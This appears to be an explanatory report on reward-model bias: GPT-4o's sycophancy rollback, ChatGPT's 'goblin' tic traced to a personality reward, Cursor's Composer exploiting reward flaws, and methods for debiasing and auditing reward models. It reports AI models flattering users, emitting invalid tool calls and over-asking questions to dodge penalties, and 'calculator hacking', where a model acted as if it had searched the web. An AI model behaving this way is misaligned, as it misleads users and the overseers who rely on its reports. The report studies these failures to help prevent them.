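The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, those ratings both train a model to flatter and improve its test results. The release decision was also a form of best-of-N selection, applied to whole models. Engineers had made many versions of the update, narrowed them to a handful using intelligence and safety scores, and then compared the finalists partly by user approval. This kind of selection can favour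 flattery even if no reward signal does.

No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy specifically, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The warnings came from people who had chatted with the model. OpenAI acknowledges that some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became a formal test result. OpenAI released the update because the test users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

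### After the rollback

Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model.

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, that version, from late March, was sycophantic too. OpenAI kept it because reverting further would have undone improvements in maths, science and coding. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic. If the thumbs signal was new in April, it can't have caused the flattery in March.

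OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, it also promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight than short-term feedback.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, but some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily active users 5 percent by the end of the year. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to prefer versions that users enjoy, even with a corrected reward signal.

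### Goblins

OpenAI also promised in April 2025 to let users choose among several personalities. One it later offered, "Nerdy", led to the second case, which *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes.

After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. The words appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" could be charming, and OpenAI did not consider the increases especially alarming.

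Goblin mentions rose again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked at where they occurred. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of the goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Part of the gap came from the personality's system prompt, which asked for playful language. But the prompt alone wouldn't explain why mentions kept increasing from one model to the next, so OpenAI suspected the training.

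OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs that the model had produced for the same task during reinforcement learning, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and others not. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2 percent of the datasets, it tended to score outputs with either word higher than those without.

That percentage measures how widespread the preference was, not how strong, and OpenAI did not publish the average difference in score. The audit also compared existing outputs instead of counterfactual pairs, which would differ only in whether they mentioned a goblin. Answers with goblins may be more playful throughout, so they may have scored higher partly for their playfulness, which the signal was supposed to reward.

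### From one personality to the rest of ChatGPT

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, goblin and gremlin mentions also increased without the prompt, by nearly the same relative proportion. The absolute rates could still differ greatly. For instance, mentions might triple from 2 to 6 percent of Nerdy responses and from 0.03 to 0.09 percent of other responses. We would expect roughly this pattern if training gave the habit the same bonus under every prompt, because a fixed bonus multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

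A habit trained under one persona prompt doesn't always spread to other prompts. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained small open models to mention goblins and then tested them under other system prompts. When the models learned the habit only under a persona prompt, they mentioned goblins in 63.8 percent of answers under that prompt and 0.4 percent under others, averaged over three personas. When they learned it first with no system prompt and then under the persona prompt, the figures were 72.8 percent under that prompt and 68.0 percent under others.

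Much of that 68.0 percent came from the first stage, which alone produced a rate of 46.4 percent under other prompts. The persona stage then added about 22 points, though it had added almost nothing in a model without the earlier training. Persona training therefore seems to spread a habit more easily when the habit is already part of the model's ordinary behaviour. The models learned by imitating written examples, whereas OpenAI used reinforcement learning, so the experiment is only suggestive about ChatGPT.

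OpenAI describes a second route, a loop through the training data. The Nerdy reward gives higher scores to playful answers, and some of the high-scoring answers mention goblins. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more common. Developers then reuse some of the model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the answers it is given. This makes the model still more likely to mention goblins, and its new outputs can be used as examples in the next round. A modest preference can grow over several rounds, as in the arithmetic of repeated selection.

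A model trained on reused outputs that mention goblins will pick up the habit even if no scorer favours the word any longer. Removing the reward stops it from adding to the problem, but developers also have to clean the training data.

### Why GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins

In March 2026, OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality, and mentions of goblins and gremlins in GPT-5.4 fell. OpenAI also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The released version of GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 did, even when OpenAI excluded Nerdy responses from the comparison.

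A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many examples containing the two words. It also showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, though most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI published no estimate of how much of the habit came from these examples and how much from the direct spread during reinforcement learning.

Employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt to suppress them. Outsiders found the instruction before OpenAI explained it. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reproduces a post from the previous day in which Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI, guessed that the model would otherwise mention goblins a lot. The instruction suppressed the habit but did not remove it, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex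 without the instruction for users who want the goblins back.

### Broken tool calls and too many questions

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a faster version of training on user feedback at the company behind the coding tool Cursor. The company turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards, updates the model and releases a new version as often as every five hours. It runs a set of evaluations before each release, but the model still learned to exploit two flaws in the reward.

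The first concerned tool calls, the commands Composer uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call instead of scoring it. On tasks where Composer was likely to fail, valid attempts tended to receive negative rewards, while attempts with invalid calls received none. Training made the valid attempts less likely, which made invalid calls relatively more likely. Composer began to produce invalid calls on such tasks and continued until Cursor started counting them as failures.

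The second flaw was in the part of the reward that depended on Composer's code edits. Composer could not be penalised for code it did not write, so training favoured asking the user a clarifying question over attempting a risky edit. Such questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did not limit them, and Composer made edits less often. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function.

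These were errors in the rules for turning behaviour into a reward, whereas the Nerdy signal had a preference for certain words.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such exploits are easier to catch when training on real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will object. This is plausible for a broken tool call, which leaves the user with nothing. The argument is weaker for flattery, because users in OpenAI's A/B test approved of the flattering version and their feedback would have reinforced it.

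### Finding the habit before the cause

In both ChatGPT cases, people noticed the problem in the outputs before any test of a scorer revealed it. Testers and then users objected to GPT-4o's flattery. Complaints about an overfamiliar tone and one researcher's request to count two extra words led to the discovery of the goblins. OpenAI audited its reward signals for creature words only after it knew which words to look for.

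A counterfactual test of the reward model might have caught the flattery earlier, because such tests usually include flattery. Nobody was testing for goblins, but comparing word frequencies between an old model and its replacement would have been an easy way to find them without having to guess the word first.

OpenAI has since studied a broader check on outputs. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply and had a newer model write a new one. An automated audit then searched the new replies for misbehaviour. The researchers found that this method would have exposed "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. In this form of reward hacking, the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web.

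The method was less reliable at predicting how common the behaviour would be. For GPT-5.4, it forecast 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the live system.

The audit also depends on what counts as misbehaviour. The researchers know of no other significant new misalignment in ChatGPT across the releases they studied, from August 2025 to March 2026. Goblin mentions were increasing during the same period, but an audit for misalignment could reasonably ignore them, because an odd metaphor isn't misbehaviour.

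### How strong the evidence is

The most convincing way to test whether a suspected reward signal caused the behavior would be to repeat the training without that signal and change nothing else. OpenAI has not published such a run for either case. It made several changes to GPT-4o at once and called its explanation of the flattery an early assessment. It did not release the weights of the reward signals or a measure of how much flattery had increased. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found that OpenAI had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, which provides some independent support for the company's explanation.

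The evidence about goblins is more specific. Mentions were concentrated in one personality, Nerdy, whose reward favoured them, and they rose together in responses with and without the Nerdy prompt. But all of these figures come from OpenAI, and most are relative. A rise of 175 percent could take a word from one response in a million to fewer than three. Mentions fell after OpenAI retired Nerdy, but this doesn't show that the reward caused them, because removing the playful prompt would have reduced them anyway. A better test would be a model trained entirely after the company had removed the reward and filtered the data, but the April 2026 account came too early to include one.

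Goblins were also unusually easy to trace, because a program can count the word in millions of responses and few conversations call for it. Flattery is harder to measure because someone has to decide whether each compliment was deserved. Developers often use judge models for this, and in earlier tests such models preferred flattering answers far more often than people did.

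## Trials of methods for removing bias from reward models

Developers who know that their reward model over-rewards some feature can adjust the score, change the internal activations that produce it, edit the model's last layer, or retrain the model on new data. Adjusting the score takes almost no resources and retraining takes the most, but the published trials don't show that the more resource-intensive methods work better.

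### Adjusting the score

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount for every character of a response:

$$r' = r - \alpha \times \text{length}.$$

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a length penalty of 0.001 points per character, so a response 1,000 characters longer than its rival loses one point relative to it. How much this matters depends on the reward model's scale. In the tests of Fein and colleagues, good responses outscored bad ones by an average of 2.8 points under AllenAI-Llama-8B and 20.2 points under one of the Skywork models. A one-point penalty would often change AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices but rarely the Skywork model's.

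A single rate also doesn't allow for questions that need long answers. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on length bias in process verifiers, describes a more flexible method that separates a length score from a quality score and recombines them differently for each query.

*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a length correction to each reward model. It treats each score as the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. Developers score a large set of responses, estimate the average score at each length, and subtract the average for that length from each response's score. They estimate the averages with locally weighted regression, which fits a straight line around each length and gives the most weight to the responses closest to that length.

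Suppose responses of 1,000 characters average 2.0 points and responses of 2,000 characters average 3.0. Subtracting the average for each length leaves a short response that scored 2.5 with 0.5 points and a long one that scored 3.2 with 0.2, so the short one now ranks higher. The method needs no human labels, but it assumes that longer responses are no better on average. If they are more thorough, their higher average partly reflects that quality, and subtracting it removes credit they deserve.

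Shinoda and colleagues tested both corrections on two fairly small reward models, GRM and FsfairX. They used RM-Bench, a benchmark that pairs better and worse responses written in plainer or more elaborate styles. The table shows how often each reward model chose the better response.

| Reward model | Correction | Better response is more elaborate | Better response is plainer | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
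| GRM | None | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| GRM | Length penalty | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| GRM | Calibration | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| FsfairX | None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| FsfairX | Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| FsfairX | Calibration | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

Calibration almost equalised GRM's accuracy on the two kinds of pair. It overcorrected FsfairX, leaving a bias towards plain responses about half as large as the original bias towards elaborate ones. Overall accuracy barely changed in either case, so a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss both the success and the overcorrection.

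A biased reward model gets some pairs with elaborate responses right only because of its bias, so a successful correction should lower its accuracy on them. Shinoda and colleagues, however, treat this loss of accuracy as a drawback of these methods.

They also used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of 60,000 prompts, and trained policies on these pairs with DPO. For a Gemma policy trained on pairs chosen using FsfairX, the length penalty shortened answers by 17 percent and calibration by 21 percent, compared with uncorrected scores. Either correction raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 55 to 61 percent. The unadjusted win rate fell from 59 percent to 55 with the penalty and 51 with calibration. Whether the corrections helped therefore depends on whether the benchmark's judge was right to favour the longer answers.

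Calibration has another weakness in best-of-N, because developers fit the curve across many prompts but best-of-N compares answers to a single prompt. Fein and colleagues found that calibration nearly removed the overall correlation between score and length but slightly strengthened it, on average, among answers to the same prompt.

### Subtracting a direction from the hidden state

A reward model turns a prompt and response into a *hidden state*, $h$, which is a list of often thousands of numbers. Its last layer, the *reward head*, usually turns that list into a score by multiplying each number by a weight and adding up the results:

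$$r = w^\top h + b.$$

Fein and colleagues remove information about a feature from $h$ before the reward head uses it. For length, they take short and wordy correct solutions to the same maths problems. They average the hidden states of the wordy solutions, subtract the average for the short ones, and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, $p$, that points from short to wordy. For any new response they compute

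$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p,$$

where $p^\top h$ measures how far the hidden state extends along $p$, and $\alpha$ is usually 1.

Suppose a hidden state $h$ has only two numbers, its score is $w \cdot h + b$ with $w = (2, 1)$ and $b = 0$, and the direction to remove is $p = (0.6, 0.8)$. A short correct answer with $h = (2, 1)$ scores 5, and a wordy wrong answer with $h = (2.2, 2.1)$ scores 6.5, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The short answer's hidden state has a component of 2 along $p$, and subtracting $2p$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, which scores 1. The wordy answer's has a component of 3, and subtracting $3p$ leaves $(0.4, -0.3)$, which scores 0.5, so the correct answer now ranks higher.

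Subtracting the direction suits newer reward models better than a length penalty does. Several of these models already penalise wordiness too much in maths, and a length penalty would make that worse. Subtraction removes the direction's effect on the score, whether that effect was positive or negative.

AllenAI-Llama-8B scored a wordy correct solution above a wrong one 56.2 percent of the time before the edit and 75.5 percent after it. Its accuracy with short correct solutions barely changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with wordy solutions fell from 83.7 to 46.6 percent, but the correction was successful because the model had been scoring by length and couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones without it. Skywork-Llama-8B improved by only 2 points, which could be chance.

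The edit for hedging worked well on all five models. Hedging a correct answer had sharply lowered their accuracy, but after the edit, hedging made almost no difference. The models' scores also kept some useful information about uncertainty. The models still tended to score direct answers higher on questions they had judged correctly, but they now tended to score hedged answers higher on questions they had misjudged.

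The edit reduced answer-position bias in DeBERTa but not in Skywork-Llama-8B. Across the four possible positions of the correct option in multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 28 points to 4, while Skywork-Llama-8B's stayed at about 8.

When Fein and colleagues combined the edits, average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost about 2 points. The researchers call this no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard.

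They also tried the length edit in best-of-64 selection, with a small Llama model as the generator. For general prompts from AlpacaEval, they built new directions from the longest and shortest responses to each prompt. The average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 among answers to the same prompt. A judge that adjusts for length preferred the edited model's choices 51 to 54 percent of the time for four of the five reward models, and 46 percent of the time for the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B.

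On school maths, the accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Almost all of the gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8 to 36.4 percent. The other four models changed by at most 0.2 points, and they had shown almost no correlation between score and length among solutions to the same question. A bias that is clear when researchers stretch a solution to nearly three times its length may have little effect on selection if the generator rarely writes such solutions.

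### When the direction carries useful information

Removing a bias direction from a reward model also removes any information about quality that lies along it. Fein and colleagues showed this by adding a label of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers. A good reward model should favour a high label on questions it can answer and a low one on questions it can't. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, removing the confidence directions raised the correlation between the preferred label and the model's own correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same edit lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal ($\alpha = 0.5$) left it at 0.35.

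Flattery is harder to correct because agreeing with a user is often right. The researchers built a direction from responses that agreed or disagreed with a user's suggested answer. On the BigBench tasks, removing this direction made all five models less likely to accept wrong suggestions, but also less likely to accept correct ones on questions they would otherwise have missed. On the maths questions, removing it raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's acceptance of wrong suggestions from 76 to 89 percent and lowered its acceptance of helpful ones from 96 to 28 percent.

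Removing a single direction from the hidden state could not eliminate agreement with false claims and keep agreement with true ones, because the two look similar there. A linear classifier that Fein and colleagues trained to tell the two apart scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For telling wordy solutions from short ones, the scores were 0.84 to 1.00.

They also class a preference for the style of particular language models as resistant to this method, because style is mixed with content and varies by prompt. The evidence for this is weaker, since they tested only how well a classifier could detect style, not what an edit would do. Removing one direction lowered the classifier's scores from 0.66–0.85 to 0.53–0.62, which is similar to the fall from 0.64–0.94 to 0.51–0.54 for answer position, a bias they class as correctable.

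### Editing the reward head

Removing the component along $p$ from every hidden state gives the same scores as removing it once from the weights of a linear reward head. In the two-number example, $w$ extends 2 units along $p$, so the edited weights are $(2, 1) - 2 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, -0.6)$. These weights again give scores of 1 and 0.5 on the original hidden states. Developers can therefore store the correction in the model without changing the rest of the system.

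*BiasReducer* makes edits of this kind for seven attributes: length, verbosity, formatting, emojis and exclamation marks, confidence, hedging, and sycophancy. It first trains a small encoder on the differences between the hidden states of preferred and rejected responses. Each attribute has its own number in the encoder's output, which is trained to track that attribute. For length, the training uses natural differences in word count and responses that a rewriter has lengthened or shortened. A separate number captures changes that the rewriter makes regardless of what it is asked to do.

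The second step finds the direction $C$ in which the hidden state varies with an attribute and edits the weights:

$$w' = w - \lambda\,\frac{w^\top C}{C^\top C}\,C.$$

The developers try values of $\lambda$ from 0.125 to 2 and keep the one that changes the scores most without lowering accuracy on ordinary preference data by more than 2 percentage points.

The third step chooses which edits to use on a new set of responses. It ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs the responses and their scores, but not the human preferences. One version applies only the top edit, and another combines up to four.

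The developers tested five reward models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Combining edits raised average accuracy from 52.5 to 60.8 percent on RM-Bench pairs whose better response is plainer, and from 67.0 to 73.9 percent on the part of JudgeBiasBench that covers surface features. On Arena-StyleConflict, a set of 1,000 pairs, it raised accuracy from 32.8 to 50.8 percent.

The last result is the hardest to interpret, although it looks the most impressive. In every Arena-StyleConflict pair, people had chosen the shorter response, and the longer one was at least 1.3 times its length. A scorer that always picked the shorter response would get 100 percent. An edit could therefore raise the score either by removing a bias toward longer responses or by reversing it.

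Some of the edits are strong enough to reverse a bias. An edit multiplies the weights' dependence on $C$ by $(1-\lambda)$, so $\lambda = 1$ removes the dependence and a larger $\lambda$ changes its sign. For the smallest reward model on Arena-StyleConflict, the method selected $\lambda = 1.5$ for length, which makes the dependence half as strong as it was and opposite in sign.

Tests on selected outputs avoid the problem of one-sided pairs. Two small generators, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, wrote candidates, and the developers used the original and edited versions of RM-Mistral-7B to select from the same candidates. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the quality of each answer and whether it was needlessly wordy. In the table, the first figure is for the original reward model and the second is for the version with combined edits.

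| Generator | N | Average words | Needlessly wordy | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16 | 246 → 221 | 65% → 55% | 4.84 → 4.97 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | 253 → 220 | 64% → 55% | 4.82 → 4.85 |
| Qwen3-4B | 256 | 265 → 228 | 65% → 59% | 4.96 → 4.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 16 | 263 → 225 | 70% → 57% | 4.16 → 4.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 263 → 218 | 72% → 57% | 4.54 → 4.58 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 256 | 267 → 225 | 74% → 62% | 4.43 → 4.49 |

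The edits made the chosen answers 10 to 17 percent shorter without lowering their judged quality, though most quality gains were tiny. Under the edited model, wordy answers became more common again between N = 64 and N = 256, by 4 to 5 points. Some bias towards wordiness may therefore remain and affect which answers are chosen under stronger selection.

The developers also trained both generators with GRPO. Training Qwen3-4B against the original reward model lengthened its answers from 274 to 331 words and raised the share of needlessly wordy ones from 53 to 74 percent. With the edited reward model, the figures were 285 words and 58 percent, and judged quality was higher. The share of sycophantic answers was 4 percent instead of 8 percent, but with 100 test prompts that difference could easily be due to chance.

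*HARVE* (2026), which shares its first author with *BiasReducer*, removes several directions from the reward head at once. In tests on eight reward models, this worked better than removing only the style-related directions or only those for one category of bias, so removing one direction per bias may not be enough.

### Resetting neurons linked to a feature

Shinoda and colleagues correct for bias earlier in the network. They run 500 benchmark examples through the reward model and record the activation of every neuron after the last token. They find the neurons whose activations correlate most strongly, positively or negatively, with each of five features: length, paragraph breaks, word overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text. When the reward model later scores a response, they replace those neurons' activations with their medians over the 500 examples.

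Suppose a neuron's activation is around 0.2 for short responses and 1.4 for long ones, with a median of 0.7. This method replaces the activation with 0.7 for every response, so later layers can't use it to tell long responses from short ones. Most of the neurons linked to these features were in early layers, which suggests that the reward models detect them before doing much to interpret the text.

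The method changed 1.7 percent of GRM's neurons and less than 0.1 percent of FsfairX's. Each model's overall accuracy on RewardBench changed by less than 0.2 points. The effect on bias was small for GRM and almost absent for FsfairX. When GRM chose preference pairs for training, the share in which the preferred response had more of the length feature fell from 54.9 to 51.7 percent. For FsfairX, it rose from 63.2 to 63.4 percent. On RM-Bench pairs whose better response was plainer, GRM's accuracy rose by about 2 points and FsfairX's fell by almost 1.

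Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that their method avoids the losses that length penalties and calibration cause on elaborate responses. With FsfairX, it may have avoided them mainly because it had little effect. Policies trained on FsfairX's edited scores still gained 1.5 to 2.4 points in AlpacaEval win rate, with or without the length adjustment. Since the edit had not reduced FsfairX's measured biases overall, these gains may have a cause other than reduced bias, such as variation between training runs.

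The researchers also chose how many neurons to reset by searching on the same 500 examples they had used to identify those neurons. They acknowledge that this could overfit the method to those examples.

### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

The remaining methods correct the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues start with preference pairs in which neither response has a given feature, such as jargon. They use GPT-4o to add the feature to the rejected response, creating a new pair to train the reward model to prefer the chosen response to the altered one. They then fine-tune the reward model on a mix of these new pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena, which keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

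Across five features, the reward models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between how often the models and people preferred the version with the feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Accuracy on RewardBench was essentially unchanged.

The benefit varied by feature. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6 to 17.3 percent for lists and from 40.6 to 44.4 percent for flattery. The reward models had not preferred lists or flattery more often than people did, so there was no excess preference to correct. The feature also appears only in the losing responses of the new pairs, which teaches the model to penalise it rather than ignore it. Adding the feature to winning and losing responses equally often would avoid this.

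In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2025) train a reward model on two kinds of response pairs that separate content from length. For the first kind, they start with a long response A that the model prefers to a short response B. GPT-4o-mini shortens A to the length of B while keeping its meaning. If the model now prefers B, the researchers conclude that A had won because of its length, and they train the model to prefer B to the shortened A. For the second kind, GPT-4o-mini writes a version of A that is equally long but has worse content, and the researchers train the model to prefer the original A. The two responses in each pair are about equally long, so the model can't learn the preference from length.

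They started with 50,000 pairs in which the preferred response was longer and generated about 945,000 rewritten comparisons. By their test, length had determined the reward model's choice in 47 percent of the original pairs. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

The main measure used Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. A reward model built on OpenLLaMA-3B scored the preferred response higher in 24.9 percent of these pairs before retraining and 49.3 percent after. A version retrained only with LoRA, which takes less compute, did so in 24.8 percent, so LoRA retraining did not remove the bias.

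An accuracy of 49.3 percent is no better than chance. The model's average accuracy on RewardBench was also close to chance, at 48.6 percent before retraining and 50.6 percent after. Retraining stopped the model from choosing by length but did not make it good at assessing content. One reason could be that the corrected labels came from a reward model's choices at equal length, not from people.

The trained policies nevertheless improved. Kim and colleagues used PPO to train one OpenLLaMA-3B policy against the original reward model and another against the fully retrained one, and compared their answers with those of Llama 2 7B. With the retrained reward model, the policy's answers were 45 percent shorter, and its win rate rose from 28.5 to 32.6 percent, or from 19.0 to 37.2 percent with an adjustment for length. Shorter answers alone don't explain the improvement, because ODIN, an earlier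 method that gives the reward model separate outputs for length and content, led to answers of similar length in the same experiment but an adjusted win rate of only 12.2 percent. It is unclear how training against a reward model with near-chance benchmark accuracy could have worked so well.

### Costs and the need to name the bias

The methods need very different amounts of data and computation.

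| Correction | Data | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Length penalty | None, once developers have chosen a rate | One subtraction per score |
| Calibration | Scored responses, without human labels | Fitting a curve |
| Subtracting a direction | Examples from about 300 to 1,200 prompts per dataset | Averaging hidden states |
| Resetting neurons | 500 preference pairs | 100 trials to choose how many neurons to reset |
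| *BiasReducer* | About 67,000 preference pairs, plus rewritten responses | Training a small encoder |
| Counterfactual pairs | Up to 412,000 new pairs in these trials | Generating text and retraining the reward model |

*BiasReducer* also retrained its five reward models on counterfactual pairs. Retraining improved results on the three benchmarks by 2.0 to 4.2 points, compared with 6.9 to 18.0 points for the combined edits. This suggests that retraining isn't worth the extra effort, but the edits are *BiasReducer*'s own method and may have been tuned more carefully.

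Most of the evidence has this weakness. Apart from that comparison, the results given here for subtracting directions, resetting neurons, editing the reward head and adding counterfactual pairs come from the researchers who proposed each method. The results for length penalties and calibration come from other researchers, who compared them with their own competing methods.

All of these methods also require someone to identify the bias first. *BiasReducer* can choose automatically among its seven attributes, but it can't add others. None of the methods would have targeted the preference for triple spaces in Skywork-V2-8B before a search found it, or the preference for goblins in ChatGPT's "Nerdy" reward before employees started counting the word. Automated searches can identify more biases, but developers need new examples or a new way to measure the feature for each one.

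## Tests of whether a bias is gone or only hidden

Developers who correct a reward model for length bias usually check whether length still raises the score on a fixed set of responses. Even when the correction passes this check, a policy trained against the corrected score may be no better than before, or worse, because the bias has moved to another feature or the correction has removed something useful.

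### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues judge a correction by comparing a policy trained against the original score with one trained against the corrected score. They check whether true quality rose or fell, and whether training changed any irrelevant feature other than the one the developers targeted.

| Outcome | True quality | Other irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
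| Contaminated success | Rises | At least one changes |
| Bias substitution | Falls or stays the same | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

In a contaminated success, the policy's answers really do improve, so the developers may never notice that it has also picked up a new habit.

Overcorrection has two possible causes. The developers may have subtracted too much, or the feature may have carried real information about quality, so that removing any of it does harm. Lamparth and colleagues suggest repeating the training with a fraction of the correction, such as a quarter or a half. If some fraction gives better answers than no correction, the full correction was too strong.

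Correcting a reward model's length bias can make it less accurate. In an early attempt, Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to questions. The correlation between score and length fell from 0.72 to –0.13, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 percent, which is close to guessing.

### A clean fix that makes answers more confident

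Suppose a reward model computes

$$\text{score} = \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length} + 0.3 \times \text{confidence},$$

where each of the three has a variance of 1 and only quality matters. In the audit, the three are uncorrelated. The developers remove the length term. The correlation between score and length drops to zero, the weight on confidence stays at 0.3, and the share of random pairs that the model ranks correctly rises from 83 to 91 percent. Every number points to a clean fix.

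The generator's own answers are different. Its longer answers tend to be less confident, perhaps because hedging takes words, and the correlation between the two features is –0.5. (Quality is still unrelated to both.) By the covariance rule, which is exact for normal distributions, training shifts each feature by its covariance with the score divided by $\beta$. With $\beta = 1$, the shifts are:

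| | Original score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.5 – 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.35 | –0.5 × 0.3 = –0.15 |
| Confidence | 0.3 – 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05 | 0.30 |

Under the original score, the reward for length cancelled most of the reward for confidence, so the policy hardly became more confident. When the length term is removed, the shift in confidence is six times as large. Answers also end up shorter than the starting model's, even though the corrected score has no length term, because shorter answers tend to be more confident.

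The reward model was biased towards confidence from the start, but nobody would have noticed this in the first policy's outputs. The correction made the bias visible.

### Why no audit score can separate the outcomes

The substitution in this example is harmless because quality doesn't change. The next example keeps the same scorer, correction and audit set but uses a different generator, in whose answers length also correlates with quality.

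| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Effect of the correction on confidence | Effect on quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | –0.4 | 0 | +0.20 | Success |
| –0.5 | –0.4 | +0.25 | +0.20 | Contaminated success |
| –0.5 | 0.4 | +0.25 | –0.20 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | –0.20 | Overcorrection |

Longer answers tend to be worse in the first two rows, so rewarding length had lowered quality, whereas they tend to be better in the last two, where the bias had happened to raise it. The audit result is 83 percent before the correction and 91 percent after it in all four rows.

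Lamparth and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that, for any fixed $\beta$, there are four generators for which the same correction leads to four different outcomes. It leads to success with one, contaminated success with another, substitution with a third and overcorrection with the fourth. Yet every possible score on the audit distribution is the same for all four, including ranking accuracy, win rates, correlations with length and any combination of them.

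Even an infallible expert who graded every response in the audit couldn't distinguish the four generators, because the grades would be the same for all of them. Adding test questions or features to the audit fails for the same reason. To tell the generators apart, the expert would have to grade what the trained policies write.

This theorem shows what can happen, but not how often. In practice, audit scores are somewhat informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise, then optimised a policy against each. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-N and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. The benchmark can therefore help a developer tell a very good reward model from a very bad one, but it can't prove that a particular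 correction worked.

The theorem also assumes that the audit responses don't come from the generator. If they do, developers who know $\beta$ can estimate what training will do by weighting each response by $e^{r/\beta}$. This estimate is poor when training favours answers that the generator rarely writes. A sample of 1,000 answers will probably miss a trick that appears once in 10,000, but training may make that trick common.

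The choice of audit set can even change the correction. Suppose a reward model penalises extra length in short answers and rewards it in long ones. Developers who audit it on short answers will find a penalty and add a bonus to offset it, while those who audit it on long answers will find a bonus and subtract it. Lamparth and colleagues simulated such a case, using the same generator and correction procedure for both audit sets. The correction raised quality by 0.14 standard deviations with the first set and lowered it by 0.10 with the second.

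### Measuring the outputs instead

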